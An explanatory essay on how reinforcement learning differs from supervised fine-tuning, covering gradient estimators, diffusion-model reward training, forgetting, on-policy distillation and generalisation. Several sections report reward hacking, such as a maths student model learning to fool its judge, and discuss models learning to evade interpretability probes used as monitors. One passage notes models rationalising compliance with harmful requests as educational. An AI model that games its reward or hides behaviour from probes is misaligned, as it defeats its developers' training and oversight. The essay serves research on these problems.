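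Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a trainer can often use final results instead of step-by-step marks. When episodes share steps in different combinations, the trainer can compare their totals to work out what each step earned. For example, if steps A and B together earn 1, A and C earn 0, and B and C earn 1, then only B can have earned the reward. They prove that a trainer can estimate step rewards in this way from a fixed set of episodes, and that learning from totals is then harder than learning from step rewards by at most a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps.

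Such a factor can still be large. Their bound on the number of episodes needed to estimate the rewards grows with the cube of the number of steps, so the result is compatible with a twentyfold saving from marking each step. The proof also requires the data to cover the steps that a good policy would take, because the value of a step that is never tried cannot be estimated from any number of episode totals.

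A reward can be text, such as the error message from a failed program, which often shows why the program failed. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the model this feedback and have it reassess its own attempt. They then train the model to match the reassessed probabilities for every token without seeing the feedback. The method can also use a successful attempt as feedback on a failed one. On single hard questions with right-or-wrong rewards, it matched the success rate of repeated sampling with a third of the attempts.

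### What "sample efficiency" measures

People on both sides of this debate use "efficient" for different ratios.

| Argument | What it measures | Per unit of |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Information in the reward | Episode or token |
| Ord on pretraining and RL | Information available to the model | Compute |
| Ord on the returns to RL | Benchmark performance | Compute |
| Critics of the bit count | Performance on the trained task | Update |
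| Morris and colleagues | Performance on the trained task | Trained parameter |

The ratios can rank the same methods differently. RL supplies less information than supervised learning per token and per unit of compute, but it can still improve a pretrained model more per update, because one bit about whether a solution works may be more useful than a thousand bits about how people phrase solutions. The last ratio concerns adapter size rather than the number of samples. A method that needs to store only a few bits can use a tiny adapter, however many episodes it takes to find those bits.

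The model's starting point matters even more than the unit. An untrained model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing one particular ten-token answer. In practice, RL would never sample that answer and so would have no success to reward, whereas a label supplies all 166 bits of it at once.

Under the strong claim, this still counts as a difference in sample efficiency, because the RL gradient is correct on average. But RL would need more samples than any computer could draw. If pretraining has raised the chance of success to 10%, the model needs only ten attempts on average to find a correct answer.

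## What changes when the reward is fixed and the estimator is swapped

If RL differs from other gradient methods only in noise, estimating the gradient of the same reward in another way should produce the same model after enough samples. Tests of this prediction are easy to misread because a faster method will usually have reached a higher reward by the time training stops, and a model that has optimised an imperfect reward further will tend to exploit more of the reward's flaws. A difference in behaviour is due to the estimator itself only if it remains when both models have reached the same reward.

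### Image generation

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, often in 50 steps. Suppose a second network scores the finished image for beauty. A trainer can use that score with either estimator.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses the score-function estimator. Its method, DDPO, treats each denoising step as an action. The model outputs a slightly cleaner image and the sampler adds a little fresh noise, so the trainer can calculate exactly how likely each step was, which the estimator requires.

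*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp. Both methods use the pathwise estimator. Only the starting noise is random, so the image is a smooth function of that noise and the model's parameters. The trainer backpropagates the score through the scoring network and then through the denoising steps. For a 512 × 512 image, the scoring network provides a slope for each of about 786,000 colour values, whereas DDPO uses only one number.

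DRaFT and AlignProp were much faster than DDPO. On prompts naming 45 common animals, DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 out of 10 after scoring 50,000 images. (This figure is corrected because the original DDPO experiments had a bug in the aesthetic reward.) Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT maximised the same score more than 200 times faster. Using a different reward, trained on human preferences, Prabhudesai and colleagues reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes with AlignProp and in about 23 hours with DDPO on the same hardware.

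They also compared the scores after 100 epochs of training, using prompts that the models had not trained on:

| Method | Aesthetic score | Human-preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.64 | 2.86 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 3.32 |

Human raters preferred the quality of AlignProp's images to DDPO's in 82% of comparisons. But both methods had the same training time, and DDPO learns much more slowly, so it may have had more left to learn when training stopped. The difference in learning speed is therefore enough to explain both the scores and the ratings.

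Reward-weighted regression is the method in the table closest to supervised learning. It trains the model on its own images with the ordinary diffusion loss, giving more weight to images that scored well. Black and colleagues found that DDPO beat it on all three rewards they tried. Collecting new images more often improved the regression method up to a point and then made it worse. It never caught up with DDPO, so old data cannot explain the whole gap.

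"Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning" attributes the gap between reward-weighted regression and DDPO to the regression loss, which only approximates the log-likelihood of an image, while DDPO uses the exact likelihood of each denoising step. If this is correct, the regression estimate is biased, and more samples would not close the gap. However, the comparison does not quite isolate the estimator, because one of the two weighting schemes tested for regression also changes the objective to reward with a limit on how far the model may change.

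### Over-optimisation and lost diversity

Both estimators led to reward hacking. When Black and colleagues used DDPO to reward large image files, the pictures eventually turned into high-frequency noise. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to reward images that lose a lot of detail under JPEG compression, which is a differentiable version of much the same goal. When DRaFT was pushed too far, the images developed strong high-frequency texture and lost recognisable content, and one showed an octopus with more than eight arms. Since training with two very different gradient estimates exposed nearly the same flaw, the reward probably mattered more than the estimator.

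The choice of estimator limits which rewards a developer can use. In another DDPO experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. When prompted for a certain number of animals, the image model learned to write something like the number instead of drawing that many, such as "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. Because the description consists of separate words, DRaFT could not have used this reward without a smooth substitute.

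The pathwise methods also lost diversity. Under the aesthetic reward, DRaFT's images improved at first and then became nearly identical. Switching off 95% of the aesthetic classifier's units at random did not prevent this. Adding a bonus for variety made the images more varied but lowered their aesthetic scores. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses the same problem in policy-gradient training.

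One DRaFT test suggests that the total amount of optimisation explains much of the damage. Clark and colleagues trained a model on one human-preference score and judged it by another. Shrinking the finished adapter, which moved the model partway back to its starting point, preserved performance on the second score better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty.

A closer test of the gradient itself is to backpropagate through only the last few denoising steps, which biases the estimate because it leaves out the effect of earlier steps. Yet after the same number of updates, Clark and colleagues reached a human-preference score of 0.350 by backpropagating through five steps and only 0.303 through all 50. The untrained model scored 0.270. The gradients grew very large over long chains, as in the chaotic simulations described earlier. Limiting their size helped the full method but did not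 close the gap.

For chains longer than 30 steps, the full gradient was almost at right angles to the gradient from the last step alone, so the two versions pushed the parameters in nearly unrelated directions. Some of that angle may come from noise in computing the full gradient.

Prabhudesai and colleagues found a different pattern. Going back one step gave a score of 2.91, ten steps gave 3.14, and a random number of steps up to 50 gave 3.30. Going back through every step each time made the model produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They attribute this collapse to over-optimisation, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that exploding gradients may have damaged the model instead. In that case, the full gradient would have failed because it optimised the reward badly.

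None of these comparisons settles whether the estimator matters at equal reward. A better test would be to stop training with DDPO and DRaFT at the same aesthetic score, then compare how varied their images are and how people rate them.

Both approaches were still in use in 2025. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) concludes that backpropagating the reward is faster and often gives better final performance. *Text2Stereo* (2025) uses AlignProp with random truncation to avoid collapse, while *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) focuses on DDPO and GRPO.

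### Control tasks

In robot control, Voelcker and colleagues came closer to changing only the estimator. They compared REPPO, their pathwise algorithm described earlier, with a version that used the score function but kept the rest of the algorithm, including the learned critic. A third version used the policy update from PPO, the standard score-function algorithm. They tested all three on 23 simulated tasks.

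The version with the critic and the score function did much better than the one with PPO's update. This suggests that a good part of REPPO's advantage over PPO comes from a critic that can estimate the value of any action, not from the pathwise gradient.

Such a critic removes a source of noise. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, so by the later steps the batch's actions come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each action's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and these ratios add variance. With REPPO's critic, the trainer can sample an action from the current policy and use the critic to estimate that action's value, so no correction is needed.

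Voelcker and colleagues illustrate the effect by maximizing a function of two variables. The plain score-function estimate wandered and sometimes failed to reach the maximum, and reusing samples with corrections made it much more erratic. The pathwise estimates were steady even with an inaccurate model of the function, though such a model biases them.

The complete REPPO algorithm earned about 33% more reward than PPO in a similar amount of computing time. About four in five REPPO runs reached 90% of the best performance and stayed above that level, compared with roughly two in five PPO runs. Some PPO runs reached a good policy and then lost it.

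Noise can therefore affect which policy a developer gets, as well as how long training takes. This is compatible with the strong claim, because larger batches or smaller steps might have prevented the setbacks. The full comparison with PPO also changes the critic, the network design and the limits on each update, so it cannot isolate the effect of the estimator.

### Probes in the loss and in the reward

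For language models, the choice between estimators matters most when the score comes from inside the model. A probe can provide such a score. It is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, and it might estimate the probability that the model is producing toxic text. Trainers can add the probe's score to the loss as a penalty or subtract it from the reward.

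If the score is in the loss, backpropagation passes through the probe into the activations and then into the parameters that produced them. Suppose a logistic probe gives a toxicity score of 0.8. The slope of the score with respect to the probe's logit is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Training follows this slope to lower the score, and it can do so by changing the activations without changing any of the model's output text.

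If the score is in the reward, the trainer normally treats it as a plain number. Write the reward as R(y, θ), since it depends on the answer y and, through the activations, on the parameters θ. The exact gradient of the average reward is

the average of R(y, θ) ∇log π(y | x) + ∇R(y, θ).

The usual RL update leaves out ∇R, the part that would change the activations directly. Taking more samples does not restore it, so here the two arrangements differ in their average gradient as well as in noise.

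The trainer can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The reward then depends only on the text, so ∇R is zero and the RL update is complete. In effect, the frozen copy and its probe form an ordinary reward model.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a model using probes both with and without a gradient passing through them. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small open model without safety training, which gave toxic responses to 22% or 23% of a set of toxic comments. In the first method, they fine-tuned it on 10,000 toxic comments and added a probe's score to the loss, so the gradient passed through the probe. In the second, the original model wrote five responses to each comment, and they used a probe to pick the least and most toxic. They then trained on these pairs with DPO, and no gradient passed through the probe because it only labelled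 the data.

They then trained new probes on the finished models to see whether toxicity was still detectable. The last column gives the chance that a new probe scores a toxic example above a non-toxic one.

| Training | Toxic responses | New probes' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.958 |
| Supervised, probe in the loss | 35% | 0.957 to 0.973 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
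| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Differences in data and objective could easily explain why the probe appears to reduce toxicity much more as a judge of text than as part of the loss. The supervised runs trained the model to imitate toxic comments and used the probe only to limit the harm. The DPO runs compared the model's own responses and rewarded the less toxic ones. The improvement from putting the probe in the loss was also only three responses out of 100, in a single run.

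The evidence about detection is also mixed. With the probe in the loss, the accuracy of the probes used for training fell from 0.974 to between 0.942 and 0.958, possibly because the model partly learned to avoid them. New probes worked as well as before. The largest fall came in the DPO run that used a text classifier and no probe, so a probe can become less accurate without any training pressure against it. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs with a probe encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads, but they did not test this separately.

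Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes the frozen-copy arrangement at a larger scale. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, trained probes to find false claims in the output of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a larger model in the same family. When a probe flagged a claim, the model wrote a correction or retraction, and other probes graded it. Those grades were the reward for about 360 RL updates.

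Hallucinations (false claims that the model presents as fact) fell by 58%. About 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which stopped it from building on earlier mistakes, and the other 12.5 came from the corrections and retractions themselves. Much of the benefit did not need RL, since inserting corrections from the original model gave a 24.9% reduction through the same effect on later text.

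The probes worked equally well on the activations of the trained model, and Goodfire credits the frozen copy with preventing the model from learning to evade them. This is plausible, but Goodfire did not compare against a run with the probe in the loss. Training was also fairly short and only modestly changed the model's own tendency to make false claims. The result shows that probes can remain usable after RL against them, but not that the missing gradient was the reason.

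### The dispute over which arrangement is safer

In forum discussions of these methods, supporters of putting probes in the reward argue that gradient descent makes the easiest available change. If no gradient reaches the activations, they say, changing what the model writes will usually be easier than changing how it represents what it is writing. One participant pointed out that a conventional reward model, which developers have trained against for years, is already much like a probe because it is a language model with a simple scoring layer on its final activations.

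Critics reply that RL can still reward evasion. If a deceptive answer happens not to trigger the probe, the policy gradient will make that answer more common. One critic thought RL might even be worse, because backpropagating through a probe may teach the model to evade only that probe, while RL may teach it a way of thinking that other probes also miss.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model answers part of this objection. The trainer never reads the current model's activations, so hiding something there earns no reward. The model can still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy represents as true, which is ordinary reward hacking. The frozen copy therefore protects the probe's usefulness as a monitor more than it protects the model's behaviour. If the probe instead reads the current model, the critics' argument applies in full, because answers that come with misleading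 activations can earn a higher reward.

Some researchers also object to every version because they want to keep interpretability tools out of training and use them afterwards as an independent test. Once a developer has trained against a probe, a low score could mean that the bad behaviour is gone or that the probe no longer detects it. Retraining the probe during the run might catch early evasion, but continued training against it could eventually make the behaviour hard for any probe to detect. Others reply that nobody has yet shown how often this happens, and that other types of probe may still work after a method breaks one type.

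A direct experiment would use the same prompts, probe and base model, and compare three places to put the probe: in the loss, in a reward computed from the current model, and in a reward computed from a frozen copy. The experimenters would stop each run at the same probe score, then check the model's behaviour and train new probes.

### Flat and sharp solutions

Optimisation can shape behaviour even if the reward and the basic estimator stay the same. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy makes the reward drop steeply. They try to avoid these peaks by maximising

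J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average reward, ‖∇J‖ is the length of its gradient, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the reward rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 on the way up a narrow peak, and from 0 to 0.9 over a distance of 3 on the way up a broad one. The slopes are 10 and 0.3. With γ = 0.01, the penalty is 1 on the narrow peak's slope, enough to cancel the whole gain, and only 0.0009 on the broad peak's. At the top of either peak, the slope and the penalty are both zero, so the narrow peak is still the better solution, and the penalty mainly changes which peak training is likely to reach.

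In one experiment, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters learned school maths using rewards from a judge, another language model that could see the correct answers. Without regularisation, the student learned to fool the judge, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In a smaller student, the gradient grew as the reward hacking began.

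Part of this improvement comes from optimising the judge's score less, since the regularised runs did not push it as high. That cannot easily explain the results of another experiment, in which Ackermann and colleagues trained models to follow instructions and stopped each run early, at the checkpoint with its highest measured win rate. For the largest model, the win rate against reference answers was 44.2% without regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation.

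They found a similar effect when they periodically reset the KL penalty, so that it measured distance from the current model instead of the original one. In theory, the best policy after several resets is the same as under a single, weaker penalty. But resets raised a small model's win rate on a summarisation task from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no strength of ordinary penalty matched this, so how the model was trained seems to have mattered. However, the resets also involved many more gradient steps, and they gave no benefit in one of the four models tested.

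These experiments count against the idea that noise is the only feature of an optimiser that matters, because the penalty acts on the steepness of the average reward, which would remain even with unlimited samples. They all use the score-function estimator, so they are not evidence that pathwise gradients would produce different behaviour.

The theory behind the method is less secure than the results. It assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, but language models choose discrete tokens, and changing one digit can make a maths answer wrong. The theory also doesn't cover reward hacks that lie on broad peaks. If a judge scored almost any long, confident answer highly, gradient regularisation could steer training towards that hack.

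## Training on a model's own outputs compared with training on given examples

Most comparisons of supervised learning and RL change the source of the training text as well as the objective, so a difference between the resulting models could come from either. People often credit RL with helping models retain more of what they knew before and cope better with situations that differ from training, and researchers have examined both advantages.

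### Forgetting at equal performance

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often damages its older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this damage after supervised learning and after RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation. The answers for supervised training came from other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. The RL runs on language models used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they gave the language models six standard tests of unrelated abilities and had the robot open and close drawers.

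A model that has learned less of the new task has usually changed less, so a fair comparison must hold new-task performance equal. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept their old abilities nearly intact, while the supervised models lost much more. The gap was widest in maths, where even small gains from supervised training came with a sharp loss on other tasks. Larger supervised models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off on the chemistry task.

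To look for the cause, they used a small image classifier that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. RL, which rewarded any label with the right parity, again led to less forgetting than one supervised version, which labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

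Forgetting closely followed KL(old‖new), the divergence between the original and fine-tuned classifiers on the digit task. A quadratic curve in this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method or labels. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, supervised learning should cause little forgetting when its labels stay close to that model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by taking the original classifier's probabilities for the correct labels, rescaling them to add up to one, and drawing training labels from the result. Supervised learning on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

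### Why RL might stay close to its starting point

Suppose a trainer samples answers from a policy and keeps only the correct ones. The kept answers follow the distribution closest to the original, as measured by KL(new‖old), among all policies that are always correct. In the earlier example, the two correct answers had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the wrong one had 0.6. Filtering changes these to 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

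Shenfeld and colleagues describe RL with right-or-wrong rewards as repeating two steps, keeping only the current policy's correct answers and then fitting the policy to them. They prove that this process ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. The proof requires each fit to be nearly exact and the available policies to form a mathematically convenient family. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form such a family.

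Ordinary RL takes a small gradient step where the proof assumes a nearly exact fit, so its result can differ. In the same example, when exact gradient ascent reached 99% accuracy, it gave the more common correct answer a probability of 95% and the rarer one 4%. The KL divergence from the starting policy was 1.02, compared with a minimum of 0.86 at that accuracy. A supervised model that split its probability evenly between the two correct answers would be slightly closer than RL, at 1.00, but one trained on labels that always gave the rarer answer would be at about 2.2. RL therefore doesn't reliably find the closest solution, but it builds on the answers the model already tends to give, whereas how far supervised learning moves the model depends on the labels.

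### Own answers or learning from failures

Unlike ordinary supervised learning, RL also makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to find out whether lowering the probability of wrong answers or the source of the data protects old abilities. One of the methods, SimPO, trains on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

| Source of answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
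|---|---|---|
| The current policy | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Other models, fixed in advance | Supervised learning: much more forgetting | SimPO: much more forgetting |

The source of the data made the difference. The REINFORCE version is the same as supervised learning on the model's own correct answers, refreshed at every step. However, the fixed answers were both older than the policy's answers and written by other models.

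In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic game. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell shows the gain on the trained task and then the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

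| Trained task | GRPO | REINFORCE | Supervised, answers from a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | gain 18.4, loss 3.4 | gain 17.8, loss 7.7 | gain 25.2, loss 27.8 |
| General knowledge | gain 14.6, loss −0.2 | gain 8.6, loss −0.1 | gain 11.1, loss 38.5 |
| Arithmetic game | gain 60.4, loss −0.5 | gain 7.5, loss −0.8 | gain 25.5, loss 36.4 |

REINFORCE learned little in the arithmetic game, so its low forgetting there is weak evidence. The general-knowledge result is stronger evidence, because REINFORCE improved almost as much as supervised training did without getting worse elsewhere. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

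Chen and colleagues then varied the supervised data. When they trained the model on its own correct answers, all written before training began, it still forgot a great deal. When the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and still matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised learning. Supervised training on answers saved from a GRPO run gained slightly less than GRPO and forgot slightly more. How recently the model wrote the answers, or whether they came from a policy that was improving during RL, therefore seems to matter more than whether the model wrote them.

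A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting in supervised training on the starting model's answers, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy, even after ten passes.

### Where the two papers disagree

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(old‖new) and forgetting. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the arithmetic game, GRPO produced a divergence of 70.6 and the model lost nothing on other tasks. With supervised learning on general knowledge, the divergence was only 48.4, but the model lost 28.9 points. Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, because longer answers tend to have larger divergences. But even within the general-knowledge task, training on the model's own initial answers produced a smaller divergence than training on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) and more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9).

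These results also conflict with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Correct answers sampled from the starting model follow exactly the distribution that is closest to that model according to the theory. Training on this distribution worked best for the image classifier, but in the language model it led to a divergence of 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO.

The most likely reason is that a language model is trained on only a tiny sample of its distribution. The classifier had ten possible labels, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt out of an astronomical number of possible texts, and repeated passes pulled the model towards those five. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives a more direct demonstration, in which Qwen3-32B was trained on its own unfiltered answers. The average gradient at the start is zero, yet instruction following got worse at every practical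 learning rate. The lab suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model and the remaining answers no longer come from its current distribution.

A fixed set of answers contains sampling noise, and the model learns that noise a little more with every pass. This may be part of the reason models forget more with supervised learning than with RL, although the strong claim treats noise as a weakness of RL.

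Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation based on the direction of KL divergence. They simulated learning with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the policy was a single curve, it lost slightly less of its overlap with the old knowledge under the supervised direction (0.64) than under the RL direction (0.70). When the policy had a separate curve for each, the RL direction moved only the new curve and left the old one largely intact, while under the supervised direction the policy lost 0.12 of the overlap. The policy also began to forget under the RL direction when the new task was far from anything it already did. A language model is probably more like the two-curve policy, but the simulation cannot establish that.

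### A teacher that grades every token

RL on language models usually combines the model's own text with a single score for each answer. On-policy distillation keeps the first and replaces the second. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer. A stronger model, the teacher, then calculates the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. Each token's advantage is

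log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. On average, these updates reduce KL(student‖teacher) for the next token in contexts the student itself produced. A student trained only to imitate the teacher's solutions gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes.

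In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model's probabilities penalised the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because it followed predictably from what came before.

Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained on 400,000 solutions written by a larger model and scored 60% on a 2024 maths contest. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. The company extrapolated that reaching 70% by training on more written solutions would take about 2 million of them, and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The higher figure includes the computation used to write the solutions. The Qwen team had earlier reached 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation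 and 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of RL.

In another test, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with RL and then used it as the teacher for a copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher with 7 to 10 times fewer updates and 50 to 100 times less computation than the RL run had used. The copy's totals don't include the training that produced the teacher, so the comparison shows only how much less computation it takes to copy a good policy than to find one. The company therefore describes RL as using most of its computation to search for strategies.

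Training a model on its own text does not have to be inefficient, since on-policy distillation does this and here took less computation than training on given text. The strong claim therefore conflates training on a model's own text with inefficiency. Much of RL's inefficiency comes from the single score and the need to search.

The method can also restore abilities a model has lost in training. Training a Qwen3 chat model on a mix of company documents and chat data lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then raised that score to 83% and the score on questions about the documents from 36% to 41%.

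Follow-up work in 2026 found limits to on-policy distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* concludes that the student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the student has not already met in training, not just a higher test score. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of another follow-up, reports that grading each token separately is brittle on long tasks.

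In self-distillation, such as the method of Hübotter and colleagues described earlier, the teacher is the same model as the student but has access to extra information. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* notes that some of the largest disagreements between such a teacher and its student may concern style. A right-or-wrong reward carries less information than a score for every token, but it is also less biased, so scoring every token is not necessarily better.

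### Does supervised learning only memorise?

The claim that RL generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes largely from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it with different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the directions changed from compass points to "left" and "right". Further tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the navigation to new cities.

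| Change at test time | Before further training | After RL | After supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Directions, text descriptions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Directions, street images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

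Both methods used the same amount of computation and started from a model that had already had some supervised training. In the card game, every attempt to run RL without this training failed. RL also could not restore the performance of a model that had had too much supervised training. The RL model had the further advantage of a checking program that identified what was wrong with each attempt and let it try again. With one check, RL improved performance under the new card rules by 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 points with ten checks.

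Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of supervised training's failure to prompts that never changed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A Qwen model trained on the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none in which the prompt renamed the moves. When they renamed the moves in the prompt but scored the model's answers by the old names, it solved 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore an instruction that was always the same. Varying the names during training raised success with unfamiliar names to 84–92%.

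Adding written-out reasoning to the training data raised this to 97–100%, compared with 55–76% for RL. The supervised model solved 40% of the hardest puzzles and the RL model solved 10%, though RL did better when a Llama model had to combine five cards. Lin and colleagues did not report separate RL runs with and without varied prompts, so varied prompts might have helped RL too.

### Loss weights, difficult examples and training time

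In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame the 1/p factor in the supervised gradient, which produces very large updates for tokens to which the model assigns low probability. They correct for this by multiplying each token's loss by the model's probability for that token. In the "Paris" example, this reduces the gradient from 0.8 to 0.16, which is the RL average. Ordinary supervised learning raised a small Qwen maths model's average on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0%, and the reweighted version raised it to 31.6%.

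Wu and colleagues reduce the weight of individual low-probability tokens in other people's text, where a low probability may only reflect unfamiliar wording or a mistake. This seems to contradict MaxRL, which improved RL by adding a 1/p factor, but MaxRL gives the extra weight to whole prompts and learns only from correct answers that the model wrote itself.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute the difference to whole examples that are too hard for the model, which supervised learning trains on but GRPO in effect skips. They grouped images by how often a 7-billion-parameter model identified them correctly in eight attempts, and trained on equal numbers from each group. Training on images the model had always got wrong raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 percentage points but lowered it on artistic versions of the same objects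 by 14.1. Training on images it sometimes got right raised accuracy on both, by 7.3 and 1.4 points respectively. Supervised learning without the hardest examples generalised better than GRPO. However, the filter depends on the model's own attempts, so this version of supervised learning uses some of the same on-policy information as RL.

Some failures of supervised fine-tuning come from stopping too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 long maths solutions. Performance in several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and passed its starting level. After eight passes through the data, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 63.3%. A single pass with smaller batches and the same number of updates reached only 46.8%. Training with a high, constant learning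 rate eventually lowered performance on most tests.

Data quality mattered too. Training on NuminaMath, the source of the maths data that Wu and colleagues used, lowered the same model's coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%. The reweighted loss may therefore work partly by giving poor data little weight. But models that learned long reasoning from good solutions also became more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after stating in their reasoning that the purpose was educational.

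The amount of data may explain much of the remaining gap. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed that GRPO typically trains on eight answers to each prompt, while supervised learning often uses one. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with RL raised its average score on 12 non-maths tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised learning with one correct answer per prompt did worse, but with about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had found, it came close to RL. It did about as well when 98,000 incorrect answers were added to match RL's total. It overtook RL when 90% of the data came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

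Some of the original gap may have come from the format of the answers. On one multiple-choice test, the model that imitated the larger model scored 1.1%, far below chance, while the RL model scored 45.7%. That test accounts for about 3.7 points of the difference between their averages.

The best supervised results in two of these studies also depended on RL. Lin and colleagues took their written-out reasoning from a model they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and Hou and colleagues took most of their best dataset from the RL run they were comparing against. Supervised learning can pass on behaviour that generalises well, but in these experiments much of that behaviour came from RL.

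## Exploration and reward hacking

The search that lets RL find good strategies can also find ways to cheat. A common argument that RL is more dangerous than supervised learning rests on four premises:

1. Most scoring methods have flaws, so some answers earn a high reward without doing the task.
2. In RL, a model tries many different answers, so it will eventually try one that exploits a flaw.
3. Training then makes that answer more common, because it scored well.
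4. Supervised learning has no equivalent of the second and third steps, because the trainer supplies the answers.

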